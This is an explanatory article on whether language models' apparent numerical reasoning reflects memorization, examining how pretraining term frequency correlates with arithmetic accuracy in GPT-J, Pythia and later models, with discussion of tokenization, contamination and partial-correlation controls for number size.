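# Pretraining term frequency as an explanation of apparent numerical reasoning

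## Numbers in training text and the meanings of memorization

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Given "23 × 18 =", it may continue with "414", although nobody programmed it to multiply. It learned its arithmetic from its training text, and researchers disagree about what a correct answer shows. The model may have stored the answer, or it may have some way of working it out. Much of the disagreement goes back to a correlation that Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*. Small open models were more accurate on numbers that occur more often in their training text. In the paper's opening example, GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters, correctly answered 432 for 24 × 18 but answered 462 for 23 × 18, which is 414. The number 24 is more common than 23 in its training text.

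### Pretraining and tokens

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and split it into tokens. Tokens are the units a model takes in and outputs, such as common words, word fragments, punctuation marks and digits. For each stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Across the corpus, the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It handles arithmetic the same way as other text, so "23 × 18 = 414" on a worksheet is another string to predict.

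GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a public corpus of about 207 billion tokens according to *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024). Corpora are now far larger. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic (generated by software). One released part of the training data holds 4.46 terabytes of mathematical solutions, rewrites and dialogue. Number frequencies measured in the Pile may not hold for a corpus like that.

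Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, use byte pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The results for numbers are haphazard. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that 710 may have its own token in GPT-3's vocabulary while 711 does not. GPT-J also uses plain byte pair encoding. In models of that generation, then, a number's frequency can affect both how many examples of it the model trains on and how it is split into tokens.

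The way digits are grouped into tokens affects accuracy a good deal. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 random additions of numbers with seven to nine digits. It got 75.6% right when the tokenizer grouped the digits in threes from the left, and 97.8% when commas forced groups of three from the right.

Newer tokenizers treat numbers more regularly, though developers have not settled on one scheme. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that Olmo 3, whose training data is public, mostly uses three-digit groups. Newer Llama models therefore predict 414 as one token, while Qwen models predict it as three.

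### What a few-shot test asks

The early studies usually tested arithmetic with a method from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A few-shot prompt shows the model some solved examples and then an unsolved one. For example, it might give the products of 24 and 31 and of 12 and 40, each as a short question with its answer, then ask for 23 times 18. The tester checks whether the model continues with exactly 414. The weights do not change during the test, and the examples contain nothing about 23 or 18, so whatever produces the answer must already be in the weights.

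On 2,000 random problems of each kind, the largest GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition but 29.2% on two-digit multiplication. The multiplication score fell to 27.4% with only one example in the prompt and 19.8% with none. These scores are long out of date, but they explain why two-digit multiplication became a popular test. Models of the time got enough problems right, and enough wrong, for researchers to study which problems they could solve.

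### Which numbers people write

People write some numbers far more often than others. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words from the late twentieth century. The number 1 accounted for 18.1% of all whole numbers. Round numbers were much more common than their neighbours. For example, 100 occurred 14,819 times, compared with 881 for 99 and 429 for 101.

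Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025) found in *The compositional nature of number concepts* that the frequency of numbers from 1 to 99 in books in six languages falls roughly with the square of the number. By that rule 23 should appear about 16 times as often as 92, and 18 about 1.6 times as often as 23.

Small numbers appear more often in text partly because small groups are more common in daily life and easier to count. People also choose units that keep numbers small, saying ten minutes rather than 600 seconds. They use round numbers as approximations, so they may describe a lecture with 99 people as having 100, but nobody says 103 to mean about 100. Some peaks are artifacts of the texts collected. Woodin and colleagues found a bulge between 36,000 and 40,000 that came largely from page references to a single news archive. Pajot and colleagues found a subtler pattern in all six languages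 they studied. Numbers built from small factors are more common than their neighbours, so 24 appears more often than 26, and 36 more often than 34.

The effect of frequency is hard to isolate because the common numbers are also the small, round and easily divided ones, which are easier for anyone to multiply. A number's size is therefore a likely confounder, a factor that affects both frequency and accuracy and can produce a correlation between them. Razeghi and colleagues note that even the rarer numbers in their tests occur millions of times in the Pile, but passages where 18 and 23 appear close to their product, 414, may be scarce.

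### Four ways to arrive at 414

A model that answers 23 × 18 correctly may be recalling the whole equation, because "23 × 18 = 414" appeared in the training corpus, perhaps on many pages, and the prompt matches the start of that string. Memorizing that equation would not help it answer 23 × 19.

A looser possibility is that the model learns associations between numbers. If 23, 18 and 414 often appear near one another, in price lists and tables as well as equations, 414 becomes a likely continuation of text that contains 23 and 18, even if the model does no multiplication. Its wrong answers should then tend to be other numbers that often appear beside the operands (the numbers being multiplied).

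The weights may instead contain a procedure that gives right answers even for numbers that never appeared together in training. To multiply 23 by 18, it might add 20 × 18 = 360 and 3 × 18 = 54. A procedure can still work better on familiar numbers. If the model's internal representation of 23 is less exact than that of 24 because 23 appeared less often in training, the same steps will fail more often on 23.

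A procedure may also work equally well on all numbers, as a pocket calculator's does. Razeghi and colleagues treat this consistency as the mark of proper arithmetic skill. The standard is demanding, since a person who is quicker with 24 than with 23 would fail it.

| Account of the answer | Rare operands | Pairs held out of training | Removal of particular documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the whole equation | Accuracy follows the count of the equation itself | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses | The answer goes when every copy of the equation goes; other pages make no difference |
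| Association between numbers | Accuracy falls with the count of the three numbers together | Wrong, unless the three numbers occur together in other text | Every page with the three numbers close together matters a little, with or without arithmetic on it |
| Procedure that works better on familiar numbers | Accuracy falls on every problem with the rare number | Right about as often as trained pairs of equally common numbers | Copies of the equation hardly matter; loss of many pages that mention 23 hurts all problems with 23 |
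| Procedure that works equally well on all numbers | No fall, once size and difficulty match | Right as often as trained pairs | No small set of pages matters while enough worked arithmetic remains |

Three of the four accounts are compatible with lower accuracy on rare operands. A correlation between frequency and accuracy is therefore evidence against only the fourth, the uniform procedure, and only if the rare numbers are no harder to multiply.

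Held-out pairs are a better test, because recall and association should fail on them while either kind of procedure should succeed. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) reports such a test, in which a small network with 701,000 parameters trains from scratch on three quarters of all 16,384 pairs of seven-bit binary numbers and is tested on the rest. A control run pairs the same inputs with random outputs, which the network can fit only by storing each case.

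Long numbers form too many pairs for a model to add them reliably by recalling whole equations. There are about 81 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers, several times the number of tokens in the K2-Horizon corpus. GPT-3.5 therefore cannot have got 97.8% of Singh and Strouse's additions right by recalling whole equations. This argument does not apply to 23 × 18, because the numbers from 0 to 99 form only 10,000 ordered pairs and a web-scale corpus could contain a great many of them.

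Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found 17, or 0.8%. But they searched for only two ways of writing a sum, so they would have missed sums laid out in a table. There are also a hundred times as many three-digit pairs as two-digit pairs, so the match rate for two-digit additions could be higher.

A model may also mix recall and calculation. It could recall 12 × 12 and calculate 23 × 18, and the calculation could use recalled products such as 3 × 8 = 24. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) similarly places arithmetic between recitation and reasoning, because the inference may be new while the rules and basic facts come from memory.

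### Three senses of memorization

"Memorization" has at least three technical meanings in this literature, and an answer can count as memorized in one sense but not in another.

Verbatim memorization is the reproduction of a specific string from the training text. Merullo and colleagues use a standard test, in which they give the model 64 tokens from a training document and check whether its most probable continuation matches the next 48 tokens exactly. For prose, a match is strong evidence of copying, because 48 tokens are very unlikely to match by chance. The test works poorly for arithmetic because an answer such as 414 is only one to three tokens long, and a model that calculated it would write the same tokens as a model that copied it.

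Wang and colleagues proposed distributional memorization for tasks with short outputs. They take a phrase from the question and a related phrase from the answer, count the documents in the corpus that contain both, and divide by the count for the question phrase alone. The result is the probability that a pure counting model would assign. Distributional memorization is the rank correlation between these probabilities and the language model's own. Applied to multiplication, it would test whether a model gives 414 a higher probability the more often documents containing "23 times 18" also contain 414. The measure takes little enough computation to use on a large corpus, but because it is a correlation, a model with a procedure that works better on familiar numbers could also score high.

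Counterfactual memorization measures how much a model's success on a training example depends on having trained on that example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, introduced the definition for classifiers, programs that assign labels to images or other data. The score is the probability that a model gets the example right after training on the full dataset, minus the probability that it gets it right after training on the same data without that example. If a model gives 414 for 23 × 18 nine times in ten when a certain worksheet is in the corpus, and twice in ten when it is not, the score is 0.7. Feldman suggests calling an example memorized when its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

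Feldman argued more broadly that this sort of memorization can help a learner generalize to new data, and is sometimes necessary for it to do so. Many datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of case. A learner that has seen one example of a rare kind cannot tell whether it is an outlier or the first of several, so it does best to memorize it either way.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the definition to language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, and compared the models that had trained on a document with those that had not. An odd news notice in capital letters scored 0.65, while a templated report on stock options scored 0.04 because the data contained many near-copies of it, so removing one changed little. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently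 Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still states the definition in the same form.

A model might well recite 7 × 8 = 56, but removing any single page would not identify that page as the source, because the equation appears on many pages. A removal experiment on a common equation therefore has to remove every copy. Retraining hundreds of models is also infeasible at the size of current systems, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the effect of a removal from gradients.

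### Why ordinary test sets fall short

The standard way to avoid mistaking memorization for skill in machine learning is to keep the test problems out of the training data. This is easy when someone assembles the dataset by hand, but with text from the whole web, the developer has to find the test problems in the corpus and delete them. Brown and colleagues tried to do this for GPT-3, but a bug left some of the overlaps in place, and retraining would have cost too much. They instead compared scores on full test sets with scores on the items that shared no run of 13 words with the corpus. For most benchmarks the difference was negligible.

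However, string matching finds only copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ in wording from a test problem but teach its solution. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. Although Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, the search found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

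They also trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half the items in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half. Accuracy did not rise on a related benchmark, but this is a weak comparison because Olmo 3 scored near chance on it from the start. So even an unseen item can be a poor test of general ability if the training data contains many items closely related to it.

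Two-digit products are an extreme case of the difficulty. The fact that 23 × 18 is 414 can appear in a multiplication table, an invoice for 18 chairs at $23 each, or a calculation of a room's area, and none of these shares a long string with the test question. A filter that deleted every document containing 23, 18 and 414 would remove a lot of text unrelated to multiplication and still miss a page that spells the numbers out as words.

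## Correlations between number frequency and arithmetic accuracy

Razeghi and colleagues measured the overlap between test and training text rather than removing it, because counting the numbers in a web-scale corpus is easier than deleting every page that contains the answer to a problem such as 23 × 18. They counted how often the numbers in each test problem occur in the Pile, gave the problems to models trained on the Pile, and checked whether accuracy correlated with these counts. The method requires a model with a public training corpus, and few had one in 2022. The study covers three models from the research group EleutherAI: GPT-J-6B, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B.

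### Counts and the performance gap

The researchers counted every whole number of up to six digits. For the problem 23 × 18 = 414, they used three frequencies:

- ω{23}, the number of times one operand occurs anywhere in the corpus;
- ω{23, 18}, the number of times both operands occur, in either order, within a window of five words;
- ω{23, 414}, the number of times one operand and the correct answer occur within such a window.

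The counts don't reflect how the numbers are used. The phrase "between 18 and 23 degrees" adds one to ω{23, 18}, although it involves no multiplication. A worked solution that gives 414 three lines below the question doesn't increase ω{23, 414}, because the numbers are too far apart.

For every number from 0 to 99, the researchers then computed the model's average accuracy over all problems with that number as an operand. They sorted the numbers by frequency and defined the performance gap as

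Δ = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

If a model gets 80% right on problems with the ten most common numbers and 30% on problems with the ten rarest, Δ is 50 percentage points. The eighty numbers in between don't affect Δ, though the paper also plots the full range. For pairs, the formula likewise compares the top tenth with the bottom tenth, after sorting all pairs of operands by counts such as ω{23, 18}, or all pairs of operand and answer by counts such as ω{23, 414}.

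The researchers tested the model on eleven tasks. Addition and multiplication had 10,000 problems each, with both operands below 100. Two variants replaced "plus" or "times" with the sign #, so the model had to infer the operation from the solved examples. The other seven tasks were conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes, with at most 100 problems each. Prompts contained 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples, and the researchers averaged the results over five random selections of examples.

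### GPT-J's results in arithmetic

| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap by operand | Gap by operand pair | Gap by operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 2.6 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 21.4 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 25.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| Multiplication | 4 | 23.9 | 61.1 | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| Multiplication | 8 | 25.0 | 61.8 | 75.1 | 76.3 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 25.4 | 64.1 | 76.1 | 77.8 |
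| Addition | 0 | 1.6 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 9.9 |
| Addition | 2 | 80.6 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 44.5 |
| Addition | 4 | 86.2 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 31.2 |
| Addition | 8 | 84.1 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 25.8 |
| Addition | 16 | 83.9 | 17.9 | 24.8 | 22.4 |

With two solved examples, GPT-J got a quarter of the multiplications right, and problems with common numbers accounted for a disproportionate share of the correct answers. The accuracy gap between the most and least frequent tenths of operand-answer pairs was 87.0 points, so it got at least 87% right in the most frequent tenth and at most 13% in the least frequent. On addition problems, it got four fifths right overall, but the gaps were still between 29.2 and 44.5 points. Accuracy could differ a lot even between neighbouring numbers. It was more than 20 points higher for 24 than for 23, averaged over all the numbers they were multiplied by.

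The gaps are larger for pairs than for single operands, but this is not evidence that how often two numbers appear together matters beyond how common each one is. The average for a single operand mixes easy and hard partners, so the figure for 2 includes both 2 × 3 and 2 × 97. Sorting by pair separates these cases, which would widen the gap between the most and least frequent tenths even if only the separate frequencies of the two numbers mattered.

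Accuracy without solved examples is a poor measure of arithmetic ability. GPT-J got 1.6% of additions right with no examples and 80.6% with two, so most of its errors without examples cannot have been due to an inability to add.

Razeghi and colleagues report that the gap tends to grow as the prompt includes more examples, and they take this as a further sign that the model relies on patterns in its training text. Their arithmetic results do not fit this trend well. The gap jumps between zero and two examples, but in multiplication it is smaller with four or more examples than with two, and in addition the gap by operand falls steadily from 29.2 to 17.9 points.

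Replacing the operation with a # made the task much harder. GPT-J answered at most 5.2% of these multiplication problems and 21.8% of these addition problems correctly. It still did better on common numbers. For addition with four examples, the accuracy gap between common and rare operand pairs was 51.0 points. The researchers suggest that GPT-J could not infer the operation and may have been matching patterns it had learned from common cases.

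### Unit conversion

Converting hours to minutes always means multiplying by 60, so the researchers expected the conversions to be easier than two-digit multiplication. For these tasks, the basic frequency is how often a number appears near its unit, such as 24 near "hours".

| Conversion | Accuracy, 2 examples (%) | Gap, 2 examples | Accuracy, 16 examples (%) | Gap, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
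| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 87.5 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Days to hours | 12.1 | 26.0 | 43.3 | 67.7 |
| Weeks to days | 13.1 | 44.0 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| Months to weeks | 30.1 | 9.0 | 84.5 | 54.0 |
| Years to months | 21.8 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 76.5 | 47.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Here extra examples often did widen the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers. GPT-J's accuracy at converting minutes to seconds more than doubled between two and sixteen examples, but the gap grew from 60.0 to 87.5 points, so accuracy improved mostly on common numbers.

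The exception is converting decades to years, where the gap shrank from 47.4 points with two examples to 2.9 with four, and then to zero. This conversion only requires adding a 0 to the end of the number, and the researchers think GPT-J probably did generalize here, though they add that they may instead have counted the wrong terms.

These gaps are rough, because each tenth contains about ten problems. Comparing the published paper with the February 2022 preprint, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, shows how rough they are. The accuracies for unit conversion are identical in the two versions, but the gaps differ, apparently because the researchers changed the program that splits the Pile into words before counting. For decades to years with two examples, accuracy is 76.5% in both versions, but the gap by number, unit and answer fell from 43.1 points in the preprint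 to 20.0 in the published paper.

The arithmetic results differ for another reason. In the preprint, the second operand ran only from 1 to 50, which made 5,000 problems per task, and each number's average covered only the problems in which it came first. With two examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of those multiplications right, with gaps of 77.6, 79.3 and 89.9 points. It got 88.2% of the additions right, with gaps of 16.8, 21.7 and 21.9 points. The addition gap by operand and answer is about half the published 44.5. GPT-J was the same model in both versions, so the size of a gap depends partly on the range of numbers and the counting method.

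### The largest gap a model can show

A model that gets everything right has a gap of zero, however its training text was distributed. More generally, accuracy limits how large Δ can be. Divide the problems into ten equal groups by frequency, and let e be the error rate over all of them. The ten error rates then add up to 10e, so the error rate in the rarest tenth cannot be more than 10e. Since Δ is the error rate in the rarest tenth minus the error rate in the most common tenth,

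Δ ≤ 10e.

A model that gets 1% of problems wrong can therefore show a gap of at most 10 points, and only if every error falls in the rarest tenth. That gap would reflect the strongest possible dependence on frequency, yet it would look negligible next to GPT-J's gap of 87.0 points.

The same argument applies to correct answers. If a is the overall accuracy, Δ cannot exceed 10a, and several of the unit conversions without solved examples are exactly at this limit. GPT-J got 1.0% right on days to hours, which is one problem in a hundred. That problem was in the most frequent tenth by one of the counts, so one lucky answer could account for the whole gap of 10.0 points.

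The limit also affects how to interpret the result for converting decades to years. With eight examples, GPT-J's error rate was 0.4%, so the gap could not have exceeded 4 points and its absence means little. The result with four examples is better evidence because the error rate of 3.3% allowed a gap of up to 33 points, and the observed gap was 2.9 points.

A model's gap is therefore zero when all its answers are wrong or all are right, and it can be large only in between. Two models with different accuracy may have different gaps even if frequency affects them in the same way. For accurate models, it would be more informative to report the share of errors in each tenth or to test harder problems. GPT-3, for example, had a perfect score in two-digit addition, so no measure based on right and wrong answers could have found a frequency effect there.

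### Model size and training time

The two GPT-Neo models were less accurate than GPT-J, and their correct answers were again mostly on common numbers. Razeghi and colleagues observed that frequency mattered much less for these models than for the larger GPT-J. Some of that difference arises because Δ, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers, is limited when a model gets few answers right.

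*Snoopy* (Razeghi, Mekala et al., 2022) presents an online tool for exploring the same data. The tool matches terms in test questions with their counts in the Pile and with the precomputed results of EleutherAI's models on more than 20 benchmarks. It is useful for repeating the original analysis, but a new test requires other models.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested whether arithmetic accuracy correlates with number frequency in *Pythia*, a set of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained the models on the Pile, all with the same data in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each model during training. The researchers used the preprint's operand ranges and question format. For each checkpoint, they counted numbers only in the text the model had trained on up to that point. The table gives the gaps in multiplication accuracy by operand, in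 percentage points, for prompts with four solved examples.

| Training step | 160M parameters | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 (end) | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The final gap for the 12-billion-parameter model is close to the 70.8 points that the preprint reports for GPT-J with four examples, so the correlation is not specific to one model. However, the replication uses the Pile and the same design as the original, which does not control for the size of the numbers.

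Biderman and colleagues describe the correlation as an emergent property of larger models, appearing in a "phase change" after step 65,000 in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The multiplication gaps look more gradual, since the largest model already had a gap of 29.0 points at step 39,000 and 47.0 at step 65,000. The smaller models rarely answered correctly even with 16 examples, as the researchers note, so they could not have shown a large gap. A larger gap becomes possible as larger models start to get some problems right.

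The checkpoints show that the models became accurate on common numbers first, and that in the two larger models, accuracy on rare numbers had not caught up by the end of training. It is unclear whether more training would have closed the gaps, because they had nearly stopped growing by then and there are no later checkpoints.

All the Pythia models were trained on data with the same term frequencies, so frequency cannot explain why the largest can multiply and the smallest cannot. Frequency does help predict which problems a given model will get right. In the review *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) makes the stronger claim that arithmetic accuracy correlates far more with operand frequency than with model size, and attributes it to the 2023 paper that introduced the BIG-Bench collection of tests. Neither study of the Pile supports that claim.

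### Testing for memorized equations

Recalling whole equations could produce a correlation like this, because equations with common numbers probably appear more often in the training data. In the published paper, Razeghi and colleagues tried to rule this out using GPT-J's multiplication results with two examples in the prompt. They first confirmed that accuracy rises with how often all three numbers in an equation appear close together, written ω{23, 18, 414} for 23 × 18 = 414. They then removed the triples with an average accuracy above 85%, which they considered the most likely to have been memorized. In the remaining problems, accuracy still rose clearly with the frequency of one operand and of both. They concluded that the effect goes beyond memorization of the numbers in an equation.

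The analysis excluded problems that GPT-J answered with high accuracy. This is a flaw because accuracy is what the test is meant to explain, and high accuracy is not a sure sign of memorization. If GPT-J calculated 12 × 10 correctly every time, that problem was excluded just as it would have been if GPT-J had recalled the answer.

A bigger problem is that recall can be unreliable. A model that cannot multiply and only recalls equations might be right 95% of the time on equations that appear thousands of times in its corpus, 60% of the time on those that appear hundreds of times, and 10% of the time on those that appear a handful of times. Removing everything above 85% accuracy takes out the first group. Accuracy in the rest still rises with frequency, from 10% to 60%, so the model would pass the test by recall alone.

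The selection probably did not inflate the correlation, because it removed the best-answered problems, many of them with common numbers, which should flatten the slope. One can fairly conclude that frequency also matters among problems GPT-J does not reliably get right. To exclude recall, the researchers would have needed to keep only problems whose three numbers never occur together in the corpus and test whether ω{23} still predicted accuracy. The paper's introduction mentions removing frequent combinations of numbers, but the researchers filtered problems by accuracy instead.

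### Causes, and badly recognized numbers

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say they may have missed confounders. The obvious candidate for a confounder is the size of the numbers. However, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that when models counted the items in a list, accuracy followed the frequency of the correct number more closely than its size.

They also say that a gap of zero may be necessary for reasoning, a word they consider ill-defined, but would not be enough to establish it. A model that had memorized all 10,000 products of numbers below 100 would have no gap, and neither would a model that got every product wrong. They recommend that anyone who tests a model's reasoning take its pretraining corpus into account. A search for copies of the test sums, like the one GPT-3's developers ran, would miss an effect that depends on how common a single number is.

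The researchers discuss the objection that GPT-J might have a procedure for multiplying but fail to recognize rarer numbers, because the embeddings of those numbers (the lists of values by which the model represents its tokens) do not work well with that procedure. They answer that recognizing numbers is part of numerical reasoning, so a model that cannot do it lacks the skill anyway. They also doubt this explanation because even the rarest numbers in the tests occur millions of times in the Pile.

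The first answer settles what to call the failure but not whether it involves memorization. The second has held up only partly. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the values of numbers can be decoded almost perfectly from their embeddings in several open models, though OLMo 2 32B departs from the usual pattern. Yet imprecise embeddings accounted for some of the models' arithmetic errors, and accuracy improved when the researchers adjusted those embeddings to follow the same pattern as the rest. Evidently, a number can appear millions of times in the training data and still lack a representation exact enough for calculation.

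Models can also do worse with rarer tokens in tasks that involve no arithmetic. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) reports that Pythia models could continue patterns of randomly ordered tokens, which they are unlikely to have memorized, but did worse when the tokens were rarer. Some of the gap in arithmetic may therefore come from a general weakness with less familiar tokens, although this effect may be small for two-digit numbers, which are hardly rare.

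The numbers in the solved examples also seem to matter. In *Study of Pretraining Bias and Frequencies*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, Taware (2023) varied how common those numbers were and tried random and deliberately misleading examples. The model performed better when the examples used common numbers, and with more examples it overcame the bias from its pretraining. A few-shot score therefore depends partly on which examples the tester chooses, but this effect cannot explain the gaps that Razeghi and colleagues found, because they chose examples at random for both common and rare test problems.

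### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published the same arithmetic test for OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's series of models with public training data. The nearest study, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), examines factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, and scores how closely a model represents each relation as a simple linear function. In two OLMo models, the score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training data, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. OLMo-7B and GPT-J reached near-perfect scores with far fewer co-occurrences than OLMo-1B needed, but three models are too few to establish a trend with size. The findings also may not apply to arithmetic, because a model could calculate a product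 but has to memorize a country's largest city.

Researchers cannot run this test on commercial models because the developers do not release the training data. These models still make enough mistakes for an accuracy gap between common and rare numbers to be visible. Ni tested several of them on Number Cookbook, a set of elementary tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. GPT-5.4 got 76.6% exactly right at ordinary lengths and 40.2% with longer numbers, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 82.2% and 50.0%. However, long numbers form too many pairs for co-occurrence counts to be much use, so researchers would have to count the pieces the tokenizer splits them into.

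## Tests that separate frequency from size and difficulty

GPT-J does better on problems with common numbers than on problems with rare ones, but these problems differ in more than frequency. The most common numbers below 100 are mostly small, and small numbers are easier to multiply. For example, 12 × 11 = 132 requires no carrying, while 97 × 86 = 8,342 requires several carries. A model that had seen every number equally often might still do worse on the second problem.

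### What else varies with frequency

A number's size can lower accuracy in two ways. Larger numbers take more steps to multiply, and people write them less often, so a model has fewer examples to learn from. Only the second is an effect of frequency, but the raw correlation between frequency and accuracy includes both.

Roundness and factors cause a similar problem. Multiplying by 20 is barely harder than multiplying by 2, and 20 is more common than 19 or 21. GPT-J did better on 24 than on 23, and size cannot explain the difference because the two numbers are almost equal. Either frequency or factors could, since 23 is prime, while 24 × 18 breaks up conveniently into 4 × 108.

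Size is a common cause of frequency and accuracy, whereas tokenization is a mediator, a step through which frequency affects accuracy. Under byte pair encoding, frequency affects which numbers have their own token, which can affect accuracy. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3's vocabulary has tokens for nearly all three-digit multiples of 10, but they found no clear pattern in which other three-digit numbers have one. A study should hold size constant in any case. Whether it should also hold tokenization constant depends on the question, because doing so removes part of the effect of frequency and leaves the part that comes from how much the model has learned about each number.

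Frequency needs a closer definition, because Razeghi and colleagues counted every occurrence of a number, whether or not it was part of a calculation. A worked calculation can give the model an example of multiplying by 24, say, but a date containing 24 can at most make the number more familiar. Numbers that are common in other text are probably common in calculations too, since worksheets also favour small and round numbers. The correlation between frequency and accuracy could therefore reflect either practice at multiplying by 24 or general familiarity with the number.

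### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities go together after allowing for a third. To allow for size, one fits a straight line that predicts accuracy from size and another that predicts frequency from size, then correlates what the two lines leave unexplained. With A for accuracy, F for frequency and M for magnitude (size), the formula is

r(A,F | M) = (r(A,F) − r(A,M) × r(F,M)) / √((1 − r(A,M)²) × (1 − r(F,M)²)).

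Take an invented example with 100 numbers. Accuracy and frequency correlate at 0.80, accuracy and magnitude at −0.75, and frequency and magnitude at −0.90. Then

r(A,F | M) = (0.80 − 0.675) / √(0.4375 × 0.19) = 0.125 / 0.288 ≈ 0.43.

The correlation falls by almost half but remains positive, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.58. The partial correlation between accuracy and magnitude, controlling for frequency, is only −0.11, so in this example magnitude predicts little once frequency is known. However, these results are sensitive to small differences between the raw correlations. If accuracy and magnitude correlated at −0.85 instead of −0.75, the partial correlation between accuracy and frequency would be 0.15.

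*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to factual questions, where the frequency of a person or thing is correlated with the frequency of the name used in the question. When questions used the standard name, accuracy still rose with the frequency of the person or thing after controlling for the frequency of the name. The partial correlation for the name was usually close to zero or negative. The same calculation could separate the overall frequency of 24 from its frequency in worked arithmetic, if someone counted both.

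Partial correlation removes only the linear effects of the variables in the formula. Controlling for size does not control for a number's factors or roundness. The result also depends on how size is measured. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-analysis of a test built from school word problems, adds up the base-10 logarithms of all the numbers in a question. For 23 and 18, the sum is 1.36 + 1.26 = 2.62. The paper justifies this measure partly because larger numbers are rarer in training data. The measure suits the paper's aim of separating arithmetic slips from failures of reasoning, but it cannot show whether size or frequency causes the slips. It also gives 99 and 100 almost the same value, although 100 is far more common in text.

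### Counting to common and rare numbers

The clearest evidence that frequency matters apart from size comes from counting. *Embers of Autoregression* tested how accurately GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could count the items in lists of letters or words, using 30 lists of each length from 1 to 100. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers estimated each number's frequency from C4, a public corpus of web text.

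They then calculated Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of two sets of values and so do not assume a linear relationship. McCoy, Yao and colleagues later used five models to repeat the test on lists of words in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). Accuracy followed frequency more closely than size in every model except Llama 3. The table shows the correlations without their signs, but accuracy rises with frequency and falls with size.

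| Model and items counted | Accuracy and size | Accuracy and frequency | Lowest possible partial correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, words | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4, words | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3 Opus, words | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5, letters | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, letters | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The last column follows from the partial correlation formula. Whenever frequency correlates with accuracy more strongly than size does, the partial correlation between frequency and accuracy, controlling for size, is at least √((r(A,F)² − r(A,M)²) / (1 − r(A,M)²)), however strongly size and frequency are correlated. So size alone cannot explain these results, although the margin is fairly small for GPT-3.5 counting letters.

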